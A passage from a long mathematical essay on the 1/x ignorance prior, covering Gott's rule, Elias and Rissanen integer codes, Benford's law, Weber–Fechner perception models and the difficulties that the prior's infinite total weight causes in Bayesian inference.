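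Caves also disputes the derivation. Long-lasting things are more likely to be in progress when we look, so if w(T) is the prior for durations in general, the prior for things we find in progress is proportional to T × w(T). The extra factor T cancels the likelihood 1/T, and the posterior is w(T) with the durations shorter than t removed. With w(T) = 1/T, this posterior has an infinite total. Gott's rule requires w(T) = 1/T². Caves points out that this prior can also be justified by scale invariance. Among joint densities for the past and future durations that depend only on their sum, it is the only one that keeps all its weights when both durations are multiplied by the same number.

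Gott replies with a version of the tramcar problem set in the traveller's hometown. Large towns have more inhabitants, so a hometown is likely to be larger than a town picked at random, and its prior should include an extra factor of n. But suppose the typical size of towns is unknown and has a 1/x prior. If we apply the extra factor for each typical size separately and then average over them, the prior for the hometown is again 1/n.

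Both calculations are correct, but one uses the 1/T prior for durations in general and the other uses it for the durations of things we already know to be in progress. Scale invariance doesn't determine which use is right, because it gives 1/T when we rescale the total duration alone and 1/T² when we treat the past and future durations as two quantities. In practice, Gott and Caves are closer than their dispute suggests. Caves accepts the rule when we can't identify any time scale, and Gott accepts that records of similar cases can give narrower limits. An ignorance prior was never appropriate for dogs, because their lifespan is well known.

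### Codes that mark their own end

Under a 1/n prior, the surprisal of n is log₂ n plus a constant. We can read this as the length of a message. If we send whole numbers as strings of bits, a number with probability p should ideally get a string of −log₂ p bits. A string of L bits therefore corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), and a string of log₂ n bits corresponds to a probability of 1/n.

Ordinary binary notation comes close to this length. In binary, 1000 is 1111101000, which has ten digits, while log₂ 1000 is about 9.97. But a receiver who gets several numbers in a row can't tell where each one ends. The string 110 could be the number 6, or 1 followed by 2. The code therefore needs extra bits to mark the end of each number.

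The Kraft inequality says how many. If every string of numbers is to have only one reading, the lengths L(n) have to satisfy

Σ 2^(−L(n)) ≤ 1

The reason is easiest to see for codes in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If you toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits, the probability that the sequence starts with a particular codeword of L bits is 2^(−L). The sequence can't start with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. For the codewords 0, 10 and 11, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

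If L(n) were log₂ n, the sum would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Adding a fixed number of bits to every codeword only divides the sum by a constant, so it stays infinite. If n has an upper limit, a fixed number of extra bits is enough. For numbers up to a million, the terms 1/n add up to about 14.4, so log₂ n + 3.85 bits are enough, apart from rounding up to whole bits. For numbers up to a trillion, the constant rises only to about 4.82.

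Merhav (2026), in *Statistical Physics of Coding for the Integers*, gives a short proof that log₂ n is nevertheless a lower bound on the codeword length L(n) when larger numbers never get shorter codewords. The first n codewords are then at most L(n) bits long, so they contribute at least n × 2^(−L(n)) to the Kraft sum. As that sum is at most 1, L(n) must be at least log₂ n. In terms of probability, a proper prior that never increases with n gives each number n a probability of at most 1/n. Such priors can approach 1/n but cannot equal it for every n.

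### The price of marking the end

In 1975 the information theorist Peter Elias published several codes that work for every positive whole number. His gamma code writes the number in binary and puts zeros in front, one fewer than the number of binary digits. The number 1000 has ten binary digits, so its code has nine zeros in front and is 19 bits long. The receiver counts the zeros to learn how many digits to read.

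Encoding the length this way nearly doubles the size of the message. The delta code saves bits by using gamma code for the number of binary digits. For 1000, which has 10 binary digits, this takes 7 bits. The nine digits after the leading 1 follow, for a total of 16 bits. The omega code also encodes the length of the length, and so on until no lengths remain to encode. It writes 1000 as 11, 1001, 1111101000 and a final 0, which takes 17 bits.

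Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, turned this kind of code into a prior. *Integer Distributions*, a set of notes on such codes, gives the length as

L(n) = log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n + log₂ log₂ log₂ n + … + log₂ 2.865

where the sum of logarithms stops before the first term that isn't positive. For 1000 the terms are 9.97, 3.32, 1.73 and 0.79, and the constant adds 1.52, for a total of about 17.3 bits. The lengths don't have to be whole numbers, because the purpose is to define probabilities.

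| n | log₂ n | Gamma | Delta | Omega | Rissanen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.4 |
| 1000 | 9.97 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 17.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 39 | 28 | 31 | 29.1 |

The delta code is shorter than Rissanen's length at 1000 and at a million, but longer for extremely large numbers, because its length includes the log₂ log₂ n term about twice. No code is best for every number, since under the Kraft inequality a shorter codeword for one number leaves less room for short codewords for the others.

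### From 1/n to a proper prior

Rissanen's lengths correspond to the probabilities

p(n) = 1 / (2.865 × n × log₂ n × log₂ log₂ n × …)

where the product includes only factors greater than 1. This is the 1/n prior with a slowly growing penalty on large numbers. To see why the total is now finite, treat n as continuous and divide the line at 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, where each point is 2 to the power of the one before. Replacing x by log₂ x turns each stretch into the previous one, and the change of variables multiplies its weight by ln 2, or 0.693. The weights of successive stretches therefore shrink like the terms of a geometric series, which has a finite sum.

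Rissanen's prior is only just proper. With natural logarithms the corresponding factor would be 1, so all the stretches would have the same weight and the total would again be infinite.

Kolpakov and Rocke (2025), in *Elias' Encoding from Lagrangians and Renormalization*, derive lengths of this kind by requiring a prior that keeps its form when we replace x by its logarithm, whereas the 1/x prior keeps its form when we multiply x by a constant. Their continuous derivation uses natural logarithms, so strictly it leads to an infinite total. But they also prove that the Kraft sum S of the omega code is exactly 1. For k of 2 or more, there are 2^(k−1) numbers with k binary digits, and the codeword for each is k bits longer than the codeword for k − 1. Together, these numbers contribute half as much to S as the number k − 1 does, so the contributions for all k of 2 or more add up to S/2. The number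 1 contributes 1/2, so S = 1/2 + S/2, which gives S = 1.

The sum approaches 1 very slowly. Kolpakov and Rocke find that the whole numbers up to 2^(2^24), a number with about five million decimal digits, account for only 97 per cent of it.

A simpler way to make the prior proper is to raise the power of n slightly above 1. Merhav considers priors proportional to 1/n^β with β greater than 1. With β = 1.1, encoding the number 1000 takes 14.4 bits, fewer than with any of the codes above, but encoding the number 1 takes 3.4 bits. Both remedies give up ratio invariance, but in different ways.

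| Range of n | 1/n^1.1 | Rissanen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 24.6% | 71.0% |
| 10 to 99 | 15.8% | 7.0% |
| 100 to 999 | 12.3% | 2.1% |
| 1000 to 9999 | 9.7% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 and above | 37.6% | 18.8% |

Under 1/n^1.1, the range from 10 to 99 has about 64 per cent of the weight of the range from 1 to 9. After that, each tenfold range has close to 79 per cent of the weight of the one before. Except among small numbers, the prior therefore comes close to the weaker kind of invariance, in which rescaling multiplies all weights by the same factor. Moving β closer to 1 makes the weights of neighbouring ranges more nearly equal, but shifts more of the probability to enormous numbers, and in the limit every finite range has probability zero. Rissanen's prior doesn't have the weaker invariance. The ratio of each tenfold range's weight to that of the one before starts at about 0.10, rises to 0.29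 and 0.53, and approaches 1 only for very large numbers.

The traveller's conclusions about the tramcars change accordingly.

| Prior | Total weight | Median after seeing tramcar 100 | Chance of more than 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | infinite | 199 | 9.9% |
| 1/n^1.1 | finite | 187 | 7.9% |
| Rissanen | finite | 166 | 5.1% |
| 1/(n(n + 1)) | finite | 141 | 1.0% |

Rissanen designed his prior for comparing statistical models by how many bits each needs to describe the data. Many whole numbers in that problem, such as a model's parameter count, are usually small, so a strong preference for small numbers does little harm. That preference is harder to justify for the traveller, who has no reason to believe that 71 per cent of towns have fewer than ten tramcars.

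## Whether real quantities and perception follow the logarithmic scale

A survey of towns would show how their tramcar fleets vary in size, without any need for an ignorance prior. People have already counted many other quantities, and large collections of figures are often spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Human senses also seem to respond to ratios more than to differences. Both facts give the 1/x prior much less support than they first appear to.

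### First digits and the choice of unit

In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the first pages of books of logarithms wore out faster than the last. Those pages cover numbers that begin with 1, so people were evidently looking up such numbers most often. Hill (1995), in *A Statistical Derivation of the Significant-Digit Law*, gives a probability theorist's account of the rule that Newcomb stated, now known as Benford's law. The first digit of a number is d with probability

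log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This makes 1 the first digit 30.1 per cent of the time and 9 only 4.6 per cent.

The formula follows from invariance under changes of unit. Any positive number x can be written as s × 10^m, where m is a whole number and s is at least 1 and less than 10. The first digit depends only on s. A change of unit adds a constant to log₁₀ x, and the digits start again from 1 at each power of ten, so we can treat log₁₀ s as a position on a circle of circumference 1 that a change of unit rotates. If the distribution of s doesn't depend on the unit, log₁₀ s must be uniformly distributed, because only the uniform distribution stays the same under every rotation. The first digit is d when s is at least d and less than d + 1, so its probability is the length of the corresponding arc, log₁₀(d + 1) − log₁₀ d, which is the formula above.

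The nine possible first digits cannot be equally common if their shares are to stay the same when the unit changes. Numbers that begin with 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 begin with 1 after doubling, and no others do. If the shares were equal, doubling would therefore raise the share of leading ones from 1/9 to 5/9. Under Benford's law, the shares of the digits 5 to 9 add up to log₁₀ 2, or 30.1 per cent, which is also the share of 1, so doubling leaves the share of leading ones unchanged. According to *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (2019), the whole law follows if even a single digit keeps its share under every change of unit.

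The textbook section *The first digit problem; invariant priors* lists the areas of 40 European countries in square kilometres. Ten of the areas begin with 1, and fourteen do when converted to square miles. The law predicts twelve, and a difference of two is unsurprising with only 40 countries.

### Why digits avoid the infinite total

No ordinary probability distribution over all positive numbers can be scale-invariant. The range from 0 to 1 would need the same probability as the range from 0 to any other positive number, but that probability must approach 1 as the range grows and 0 as it shrinks. Hill credits this objection to the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

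Hill assigns probabilities only to events that depend solely on a number's significant digits. "First digit 1" is such an event, and it covers the ranges from 1 to 2, from 10 to 20, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on without end. "Between 1 and 2" is not, because 1.5, 15 and 0.15 have the same significant digits. Every possible event of the permitted kind includes numbers as small and as large as we like, so the argument about shrinking and stretching does not apply. Hill proves that exactly one probability distribution on these events is scale-invariant, and it gives Benford's law.

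In terms of the 1/x prior, Hill combines all the tenfold ranges into one. Each range has the same weight, ln 10, and the same pattern within it, so one range can represent them all and their infinite number no longer matters. This also removes the freedom to use any power law, which two observers had when their priors only needed to be proportional. The nine digit probabilities must add up to 1 in every unit, so if the probabilities in two units are proportional, they are equal.

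However, the size of the quantities cannot be inferred from how well their first digits fit Benford's law. A 1/x density satisfies the law exactly whether it is confined to the range from 1 to 10 or the range from a million to ten million. The law also does not require equal weight for equal ratios. A log-normal distribution in which log₁₀ x has a standard deviation of 1 puts 68 per cent of its probability within a factor of ten of the median, but its first digits still match the law almost perfectly.

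### What the counts show

Newcomb offered no data. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered the pattern, apparently without knowing of Newcomb's paper. His *The law of anomalous numbers* (1938) reports 20,229 first digits from twenty tables, with figures from sources including rivers, chemical compounds, baseball and newspapers. On average, 30.6 per cent of the entries in a table began with 1, which is suspiciously close to the logarithmic prediction. Hill cites convincing evidence from Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that Benford adjusted his rounding to improve the fit, although Hill finds the unadjusted data remarkably close too.

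Later collections gave similar results. Hill lists the populations of 3,141 US counties, 91,022 reports of interest income to the US tax authorities, and the half-lives of 477 radioactive decays. Accounting data fit regularly enough that investigators look for departures from the pattern to find invented figures. The Brooklyn district attorney's office used such tests in cases against groups at seven New York companies.

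Other data do not follow Benford's law. Telephone numbers in one region tend to share their first digits, and tables of square roots fit badly. Many of Benford's own tables fit poorly individually, but the combined collection came closest, which led Hill to a second theorem. Suppose we pick many distributions at random, take a sample from each and pool the samples. If the selection favours no unit on average, the digits of the pooled samples approach Benford's law, even if none of the separate distributions follows it. Hill's example of a biased selection is the volumes of European drinks, which manufacturers choose with litres in mind. The volumes of European mammals are more likely to be unbiased.

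The theorem explains why the numbers on a newspaper's front page can fit Benford's law better than any one of its tables. But its assumption that no unit is favoured on average is equivalent to Benford's law for the pooled data, so the theorem leaves open whether the way people collect figures meets that assumption. Hill compares it to assuming independence in the law of large numbers, which is often reasonable but can't be proved for a real process.

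The largest test comes from astronomy. *Benford's law in the Gaia universe* (de Jong, de Bruijne and De Ridder, 2020) examined the Gaia satellite's catalogue, which has parallaxes for 1.3 billion sources. A star's parallax is the small apparent shift in its position as the Earth goes round the Sun, and it is smaller for more distant stars. The paper also examined the 243,291 stars with estimated distances under 100 parsecs (about 326 light years). Their digits closely match a model in which stars fill space evenly.

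| First digit | Benford's law | Gaia parallaxes | Distances under 100 parsecs, even-density model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 25.6% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 16.7% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 7 | 5.8% | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 4.3% | 27.1% |

Nearby distances reverse Benford's law, with larger first digits more common than smaller ones, because volume grows with the cube of distance. The shell from 90 to 100 parsecs has about 39 times the volume of the shell from 10 to 20. Distances for the whole catalogue also don't follow the law. Their most common first digits are 2 and 3, partly because they were estimated using a prior about the shape of the galaxy.

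The parallaxes roughly follow Benford's law, but de Jong and colleagues trace this partly to measurement error. For most of the stars, the error is larger than the parallax, and 26 per cent of the recorded values are negative, so the digit count ignores the sign. When the astronomers took exact parallaxes from a simulated galaxy and added errors typical of a faint star, the mismatch with Benford's law fell by about half.

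They also tried using the law to calibrate the instrument. Gaia's parallaxes have a small constant offset, which other methods put at roughly −50 millionths of an arcsecond. The offset that gives the best fit to Benford's law is +260 millionths, because that value happens to make the spread of parallaxes symmetrical. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) notes that the law's accuracy also varies in international trade data, and that analysts have proposed other ways to examine the digits where it does not hold.

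### From a collection to a single unknown

Even if the data fitted Benford's law perfectly, that would not justify a 1/x prior for one particular unknown, because the law describes how often digits occur in a collection and a prior describes what someone knows about one quantity. If we knew that a number was drawn at random from Benford's tables, it would be sensible to give it a 30 per cent chance of starting with 1, but we would be relying on his records, not on ignorance of the unit.

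Usually we also know what kind of quantity we have. If a star is known to be within 100 parsecs, Benford's law gives a 4.6 per cent probability that its distance in parsecs starts with a 9, but the true frequency is about 27 per cent. Caves made the same point about durations with his bets about old dogs. The nearby stars don't refute the 1/x prior, because Jaynes derived it for someone who doesn't know how the values are distributed, and his argument implies nothing about frequencies.

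*Notes on scale-invariance and base-invariance for Benford's Law* (2013) recommends distinguishing Benford's law as an empirical observation from the mathematical distribution of the same name. *The first digit problem; invariant priors* uses first digits to introduce invariant priors but says that the problem isn't really one of statistical inference.

### Weber's law and Fechner's logarithm

Weber's law, named after the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Weber, states that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a constant fraction of the stimulus. For loudness, *Why do we perceive logarithmically?* (Varshney and Sun, 2013) gives this change as about 1 decibel, a 26 per cent increase in sound intensity. A tenfold range of intensity therefore contains about ten noticeable steps, whether the sounds are quiet or loud.

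Gustav Fechner turned this into a law about sensation. If S is the strength of the stimulus and S₀ the weakest stimulus a person can perceive, the perceived intensity is

P = K log(S/S₀)

for some constant K. This is the Weber–Fechner law. The usual derivation treats each noticeable step as an equal step in sensation and adds them up. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, show that Fechner himself did not need noticeable steps. He started from the principle that the perceived difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio. If such differences also add up along the scale, the difference g for a ratio pq must be g(p) + g(q), the same equation that makes surprisal a logarithm.

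### Different internal scales with the same thresholds

Weber's law describes which differences people can notice, but not how the brain represents each stimulus. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, use Fisher information to separate the two. Suppose a stimulus s produces an internal response that varies randomly around an average. A small change in s is easy to notice if it shifts the average by a large amount relative to this random variation, or noise. Sensitivity is therefore the slope of the average response divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and Weber's law requires it to be proportional to 1/s. At least three quite different representations meet this condition.

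| Average response | Noise | Slope divided by noise |
|---|---|---|
| log s | constant | proportional to 1/s |
| s | proportional to s | proportional to 1/s |
| (log s)², for s above 1 | proportional to log s | proportional to 1/s |

Any smoothly increasing internal response to a stimulus of magnitude s is consistent with Weber's law, provided the noise is proportional to the slope of the response multiplied by s. Discrimination experiments alone therefore cannot show that the internal scale is logarithmic.

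To narrow the choice, Zhou and colleagues add people's ratings of intensity, which they take to reflect the average response. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens found that such ratings follow power laws, with exponents from about 0.33 for the brightness of a small light to 3.5 for electric shocks to the fingertips. A power-law response is compatible with Weber's law for any exponent, as long as the noise grows in proportion to the response, although Stevens thought his findings refuted Fechner.

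Zhou and colleagues then tested their approach on sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and the loudness of two kinds of sound. They fitted a curve to the discrimination thresholds and combined it with a model of the noise to predict the ratings. A model in which the noise grows with the response, as it does in real neurons, predicted all five well. A model with constant noise, the assumption that leads to Fechner's logarithm, did worse, though it generally did better than two simpler models of growing noise. The result depends on assuming that ratings directly measure what people perceive, which some psychologists reject.

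Adding up sensitivity between two stimuli gives the logarithm of their ratio, whichever representation is correct. This is again the Fisher–Rao distance, with the senses as the measuring instrument. Since the Fisher information is proportional to 1/s², Jeffreys's general rule would give a stimulus observed in this way a prior proportional to 1/s, but this prior does not describe which stimuli are common.

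The way some people place numbers on a line is evidence for an internal logarithmic scale. Varshney and Sun report that kindergarten children asked to place numbers on a line from 1 to 10 put 3 near the middle, where a logarithmic scale would put 3.16. Older schoolchildren space the numbers evenly, but adults of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words, use a compressed scale like the younger children's.

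Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues (2021) questioned this interpretation in *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding, Explain Nonlinear Number-to-Space*. They asked 78 adults to place groups of dots on a number line nine times. The first placements were heavily compressed, but later ones were more even. A fixed logarithmic code should not fade over nine trials, so they attributed the compression to uncertainty and prior assumptions.

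Precision also depends on the task. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* compared judgments of numbers drawn from narrow and wide ranges, and found that imprecision grew with the width of the range, but less than proportionally. In 2025, *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* attributed Weber's law to the way competing options suppress one another during a decision. On that account, people could obey the law without representing the stimulus on a logarithmic scale.

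### Why a logarithmic scale might be efficient

Several models instead derive the scale that would serve an animal best. If the brain can distinguish only a limited number of levels of a stimulus x, with m(x) levels per unit of x, then the typical error is about 1/m(x) and the relative error is about 1/(x m(x)). The scale is logarithmic when m(x) is proportional to 1/x.

Portugal and Svaiter minimise the largest relative error, which does not depend on how often each stimulus occurs. With 30 levels between 1 and 1000, a logarithmic scale makes each level cover a ratio of about 1.26, and the best choice of representative values keeps the relative error under 12 per cent. Levels of equal width give an error of up to 94 per cent at the bottom of the range. The logarithmic scale is optimal because the 30 ratios must multiply to 1000, so making one smaller makes another larger.

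Sun, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for Bayesian optimality of psychophysical laws*, minimise the average relative error, which does depend on the distribution p(x) of stimuli. If we square the relative error and fix the number of levels, the best density is

m(x) ∝ (p(x)/x²)^(1/3)

The best scale is exactly logarithmic only if p(x) is proportional to 1/x. If all stimuli from 1 to 1000 are equally common, the best scale follows the cube root of x. Varshney and Sun describe the logarithm as nearly optimal for any power-law distribution. This seems generous, because with a 1/x² distribution over the same range, the logarithmic scale's root-mean-square relative error is about 56 per cent above the minimum.

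The result changes if the brain compresses its output, using short codes for common levels and long ones for rare levels. The constraint is then the average code length instead of the number of levels. p(x) cancels out, so m(x) ∝ 1/x is best for any distribution of stimuli. Varshney and Sun think such compression is plausible for numbers, which people store for later use, but less plausible for urgent sensations, because good compression takes time.

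They also tested the version without compression on recordings of rainforest mammals and of a man speaking English. From the measured sound intensities, the model predicted a nearly logarithmic scale of loudness. This is a weak test because the logarithmic shape comes mostly from the choice of relative error, since the formula above contains only the cube root of the distribution. The recordings also covered only about 45 to 60 decibels, a thirtyfold range of intensity.

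Two other models don't assume that relative error is what matters. In Wei and Stocker's proposal, as described in *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (Howard and Shankar, 2016), every receptor should carry the same amount of information about the world. The density of receptors is then proportional to p(x), the distribution of stimuli, so the scale is logarithmic only if p(x) ∝ 1/x. Piantadosi's model of the number sense assumes that the need to represent a number n falls as a power of n. To minimise average absolute error, the density of levels should be proportional to √p(n), so the scale is logarithmic only if p(n) ∝ 1/n². A later model, in Cheyette and Piantadosi's *A unified account of numerosity perception*, minimises average squared error with a limited capacity for information. It represents small numbers exactly and larger ones approximately, as people do.

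### A scale for an unknown world

Howard and Shankar object that these models either assume that relative error matters without explaining why, or assume particular statistics that vary between environments. They consider a row of receptors that sample some unknown feature of the world along a line, such as brightness across the field of view. The feature stays constant over some distance and then changes, and nothing is known about that distance.

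Neighbouring receptors are redundant if they usually register the same value. Howard and Shankar require each receptor to be as redundant with the next one as with the previous one. The previous gap is the only length in the problem, so the next gap must be a fixed multiple of it. Their worked example applies Gott's rule for durations to distances. The next gap should be twice as wide as the previous one if neighbouring receptors register the same value 60 per cent of the time, and the same width if they do so two thirds of the time.

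This argument alone doesn't give a logarithm, because equal gaps, as in the second case, also have a constant ratio. Howard and Shankar therefore also require the whole row to carry as much information about coarse features as about fine ones. Equal spacing doesn't meet this requirement, because a feature that changes ten times less often produces a tenth as many distinct values across the row.

Receptor gaps that grow by a constant percentage nearly work, but they convey too little about the finest features. Spacing the receptors near zero evenly fixes this. If each later gap is 10 per cent wider than the one before, ten evenly spaced receptors are enough, and the row conveys about 11 distinct values over a wide range of scales. Another 100 receptors beyond these ten extend the row to nearly 14,000 times the length of the evenly spaced stretch.

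This resembles the eye, which has a densely packed centre, the fovea. In macaque monkeys, the width of the region to which a visual neuron responds grows roughly in proportion to its distance from the centre of gaze, except in the fovea. Howard and Shankar's model also predicts the size of the fovea from the growth rate outside it, but published measurements so far match this prediction only roughly. The evidence for time and number is qualitative.

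| Model | Assumption about the world | Assumption about error | 1/x distribution needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal and Svaiter | Stimuli lie between known limits | Largest relative error matters | No |
| Sun and colleagues, fixed number of levels | Known distribution of stimuli | Average relative error matters | Yes, for an exact logarithm |
| Sun and colleagues, with compression | Any distribution of stimuli | Average relative error matters | No |
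| Wei and Stocker | Known distribution of stimuli | None; receptors carry equal information | Yes |
| Piantadosi | Need for a number falls as a power of it | Average absolute error matters | No, 1/n² |
| Howard and Shankar | Unknown, with no preferred scale | None; neighbours equally redundant, all scales served equally | No |

In the two models that need 1/x, it describes how often stimuli of each size occur. Researchers can measure that frequency, and it may turn out to follow a different distribution. Portugal and Svaiter's model and the compression model derive the logarithm from relative error, so they assume from the start that ratios matter. Howard and Shankar come closest to Jaynes, because they too begin with someone who knows nothing about the scale. Their general argument works with a uniform prior or any power law for the unknown distance, so even there a logarithmic scale does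 not imply a 1/x prior.

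## What goes wrong because the 1/x prior has infinite total weight

Howard and Shankar's receptors are evenly spaced near zero, so they need only a finite number. Purely logarithmic spacing would need infinitely many, because each tenfold step towards zero takes as many receptors as the last. The 1/x prior has the same problem. Its weight between a and b is ln(b/a), which grows without limit as b increases or as a approaches zero. In many problems the data make the weight finite at both ends, but in some common ones it stays infinite near zero.

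### When data remove the infinities

The posterior is proportional to L(x)/x, where L(x) is the likelihood. Its total weight at large x is finite if L(x) falls at least as fast as some negative power of x, however small. Its total weight near zero is finite if L(x) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of x, however small. But if L(x) approaches a positive value as x goes to zero, the posterior there is roughly proportional to 1/x, so its total weight is still infinite.

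For n normal measurements with a known mean, the likelihood of the standard deviation σ is proportional to σ^(−n) e^(−S/(2σ²)), where S is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean. Multiplying the 1/σ prior by this likelihood makes the total weight finite, because the first factor reduces the weight at large σ and the second reduces it near zero. A single measurement is enough, unless it equals the mean exactly. The tramcar problem is simpler because whole numbers start at 1, so the prior has infinite weight only at the upper end.

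The 1/x prior causes problems when an experiment can't distinguish between small values of the unknown x. If every x below some level predicts practically the same data, any evidence against that whole range is equally strong evidence against x = 0. The prior gives the range infinite weight, so the range outweighs all larger values.

### Counting no events

The 1/λ prior gives no proper posterior when a count finds no decays. After an empty count over a time t, the posterior is proportional to e^(−λt)/λ. As λ approaches zero, e^(−λt) approaches 1, so the expression is close to 1/λ and its integral diverges.

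Suppose we exclude values of λt below a small cut-off ε. The weight above λt = 1 is the integral of e^(−u)/u from 1 to infinity, which is 0.219. The weight above ε is close to ln(1/ε) − 0.577, so

P(λt > 1) ≈ 0.219 / (ln(1/ε) − 0.577)

This is about 3.5 per cent with a cut-off of one thousandth, which for a one-minute count means one decay in 17 hours. With a cut-off of one millionth, or one decay in about two years, it is about 1.7 per cent.

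| Prior | Cut-off on λt | Probability that λt exceeds 1 | 95% upper limit on λt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/λ | one thousandth | 3.5% | 0.79 |
| 1/λ | one millionth | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| 1/λ | one trillionth | 0.8% | 0.17 |
| λ^(−1/2), from Jeffreys's general rule | none | 15.7% | 1.92 |
| Flat | none | 36.8% | 3.0 |

As the cut-off approaches zero, so does the upper limit, however long the count. The prior has infinite weight both near zero and at high rates, and a count with no decays removes only the infinity at high rates. Taken literally, the prior would therefore make us certain that the source is inert after one second without a decay.

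If one decay is observed instead of none, the likelihood gains a factor of λ, which cancels the prior's 1/λ and leaves a posterior proportional to e^(−λt). The upper limit is then 3.0, the same as the flat prior gives when no decays are observed.

Physicists who search for rare events need an upper limit most when they have seen none. Kahrimanis (2002), in *Objectively derived default "prior" depends on stopping rule*, notes that the flat prior then agrees with the frequentist 95 per cent limit of λt = 3.0, the value at which a count would be zero only 5 per cent of the time. He also quotes the physicist Prosper, who holds that the data are insufficient if the answer depends heavily on the prior. That seems right about low rates, which a count of zero can't distinguish. But a count of zero is evidence against high rates, and values of λt well above 3 are improbable in every row of the table.

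### Differences between groups

The second case is common in applied statistics. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) uses eight experiments on coaching for a school aptitude test, each in a different school. The true effect of coaching may differ between schools, and τ is its standard deviation across them. A model is called hierarchical when, as here, the quantities we measure come from a distribution that is itself unknown.

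A 1/τ prior on τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, gives an improper posterior. The prior has infinite weight near τ = 0, and the likelihood stays positive there because the true effects could all be equal, with measurement error producing the differences in experimental results. The 1/σ prior works for the standard deviation of measurement errors because measurements that differ rule out σ = 0. Gelman concludes that a prior for τ must not put infinite weight near zero.

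An example from Berger and colleagues shows how little the data may reveal. There are five groups, each with an average whose error variance is 1, and the squared deviations of these averages from their overall mean add up to 5. With a flat prior on the common mean, the likelihood of τ is proportional to

(1 + τ²)^(−2) e^(−2.5/(1 + τ²))

This is 0.082 at τ = 0, peaks at 0.087 at τ = 0.5 and falls to 0.072 at τ = 1. The data barely distinguish identical groups from groups that differ by about as much as the measurement error, so the answer depends on the prior.

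| Prior on τ | Cut-off on τ | Probability that τ exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/τ | one thousandth | 6.8% |
| 1/τ | one millionth | 3.5% |
| 1/τ | one trillionth | 1.8% |
| Flat | none | 45% |

Berger and colleagues recommend a prior equivalent to the flat one. This prior needs at least three groups, because with fewer the posterior has infinite weight at large τ. Gelman also recommended the flat prior in 2006, but warned that it could lead to overestimates of τ with only four or five groups.

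Ratio invariance allows priors other than 1/τ here, because the investigator knows the standard error s of each average, and a change of unit rescales s along with τ. If the prior may depend on s, it can be any density of the form g(τ/s)/τ, where g is an arbitrary function. A flat density of height 1/s is one example. Another is τ/(s² + τ²), which Jeffreys's general rule gives if we treat the common mean separately. That density behaves like 1/τ when τ is much larger than s, but it falls to zero at τ = 0. Kass and Wasserman note that the general rule gives a proper posterior for this model.

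The error s sets a scale for τ, just as the length of a count sets one for λ. A prior that does not depend on this scale may give no posterior.

### Comparing models

An improper prior also causes trouble when we compare models, even if each gives a valid posterior. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds on the first model by this factor gives the posterior odds. If a model contains an unknown, we average the probability of the data over the prior for that unknown.

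Suppose that one model fixes a decay rate at 1 per minute, while the other leaves it unknown with a prior of c/λ. We observe 3 decays in a minute. The fixed-rate model gives this a probability of e^(−1)/6, or 0.061. The other gives it

∫ (c/λ) × e^(−λ) λ³/6 dλ = c/3

so the Bayes factor in favour of the unknown rate is about 5.4c. When we estimate λ, the constant c cancels. Here it appears in only one of the two probabilities, so it stays in the answer. We would normally choose c to make the prior's total weight 1, but no value of c does that for an infinite total. The Bayes factor can be anything we like.

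Limits on λ fix c, but then the limits determine the verdict.

| Limits on λ, per minute | Posterior mean of λ | Bayes factor for the unknown rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10 | 2.98 | 1.18 |
| 0.001 to 1000 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| One millionth to one million | 3.00 | 0.20 |

The narrowest limits slightly favour the unknown rate, while the widest favour the fixed rate by about five to one. Wider limits spread the prior over more rates that predict the data badly, which lowers the average likelihood. Penalising a model for being vague is reasonable, but the size of this penalty depends on limits that hardly affect the estimate of λ, so someone who chose them carelessly for estimation would have no reason to notice their effect on the comparison.

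If both models contain the same unknown, such as the standard deviation σ of the errors, we can give it the same prior in both so that the constant cancels. Jeffreys relied on this. According to Kass and Wasserman, he generally kept his estimation priors for unknowns that both models share, but used different priors for the quantity being tested.

To test whether a proportion has a particular value, Jeffreys used a flat prior from 0 to 1 for the alternative, which has a total weight of 1. To test whether a normal mean μ is zero, he gave μ/σ a Cauchy distribution. He wanted the test to reject zero with certainty if all the measurements agreed exactly on some other value. This requires a prior with very heavy tails, and he considered the Cauchy distribution the simplest that would work.

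The Cauchy prior gives a probability of one half that μ is within one σ of zero, which is a definite assumption about how large an effect is likely to be. Jeffreys was thus willing to assume nothing about the size of an unknown when estimating it, but not when testing whether it was zero. Kass and Wasserman favour a similar compromise, a normal prior that contains as much information about the tested quantity as one observation would.

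### Ignorance as an idealisation

Jaynes accepted the 1/x prior despite its infinite total weight. He compared complete ignorance to a point in Euclidean geometry, which is useful even though no physical point exists. The 1/x density is then only the measure for a maximum-entropy calculation, which adds what we know.

For example, suppose that records of similar sources tell us the average of λ and the average of ln λ. Maximising the entropy relative to 1/λ gives a prior proportional to

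λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

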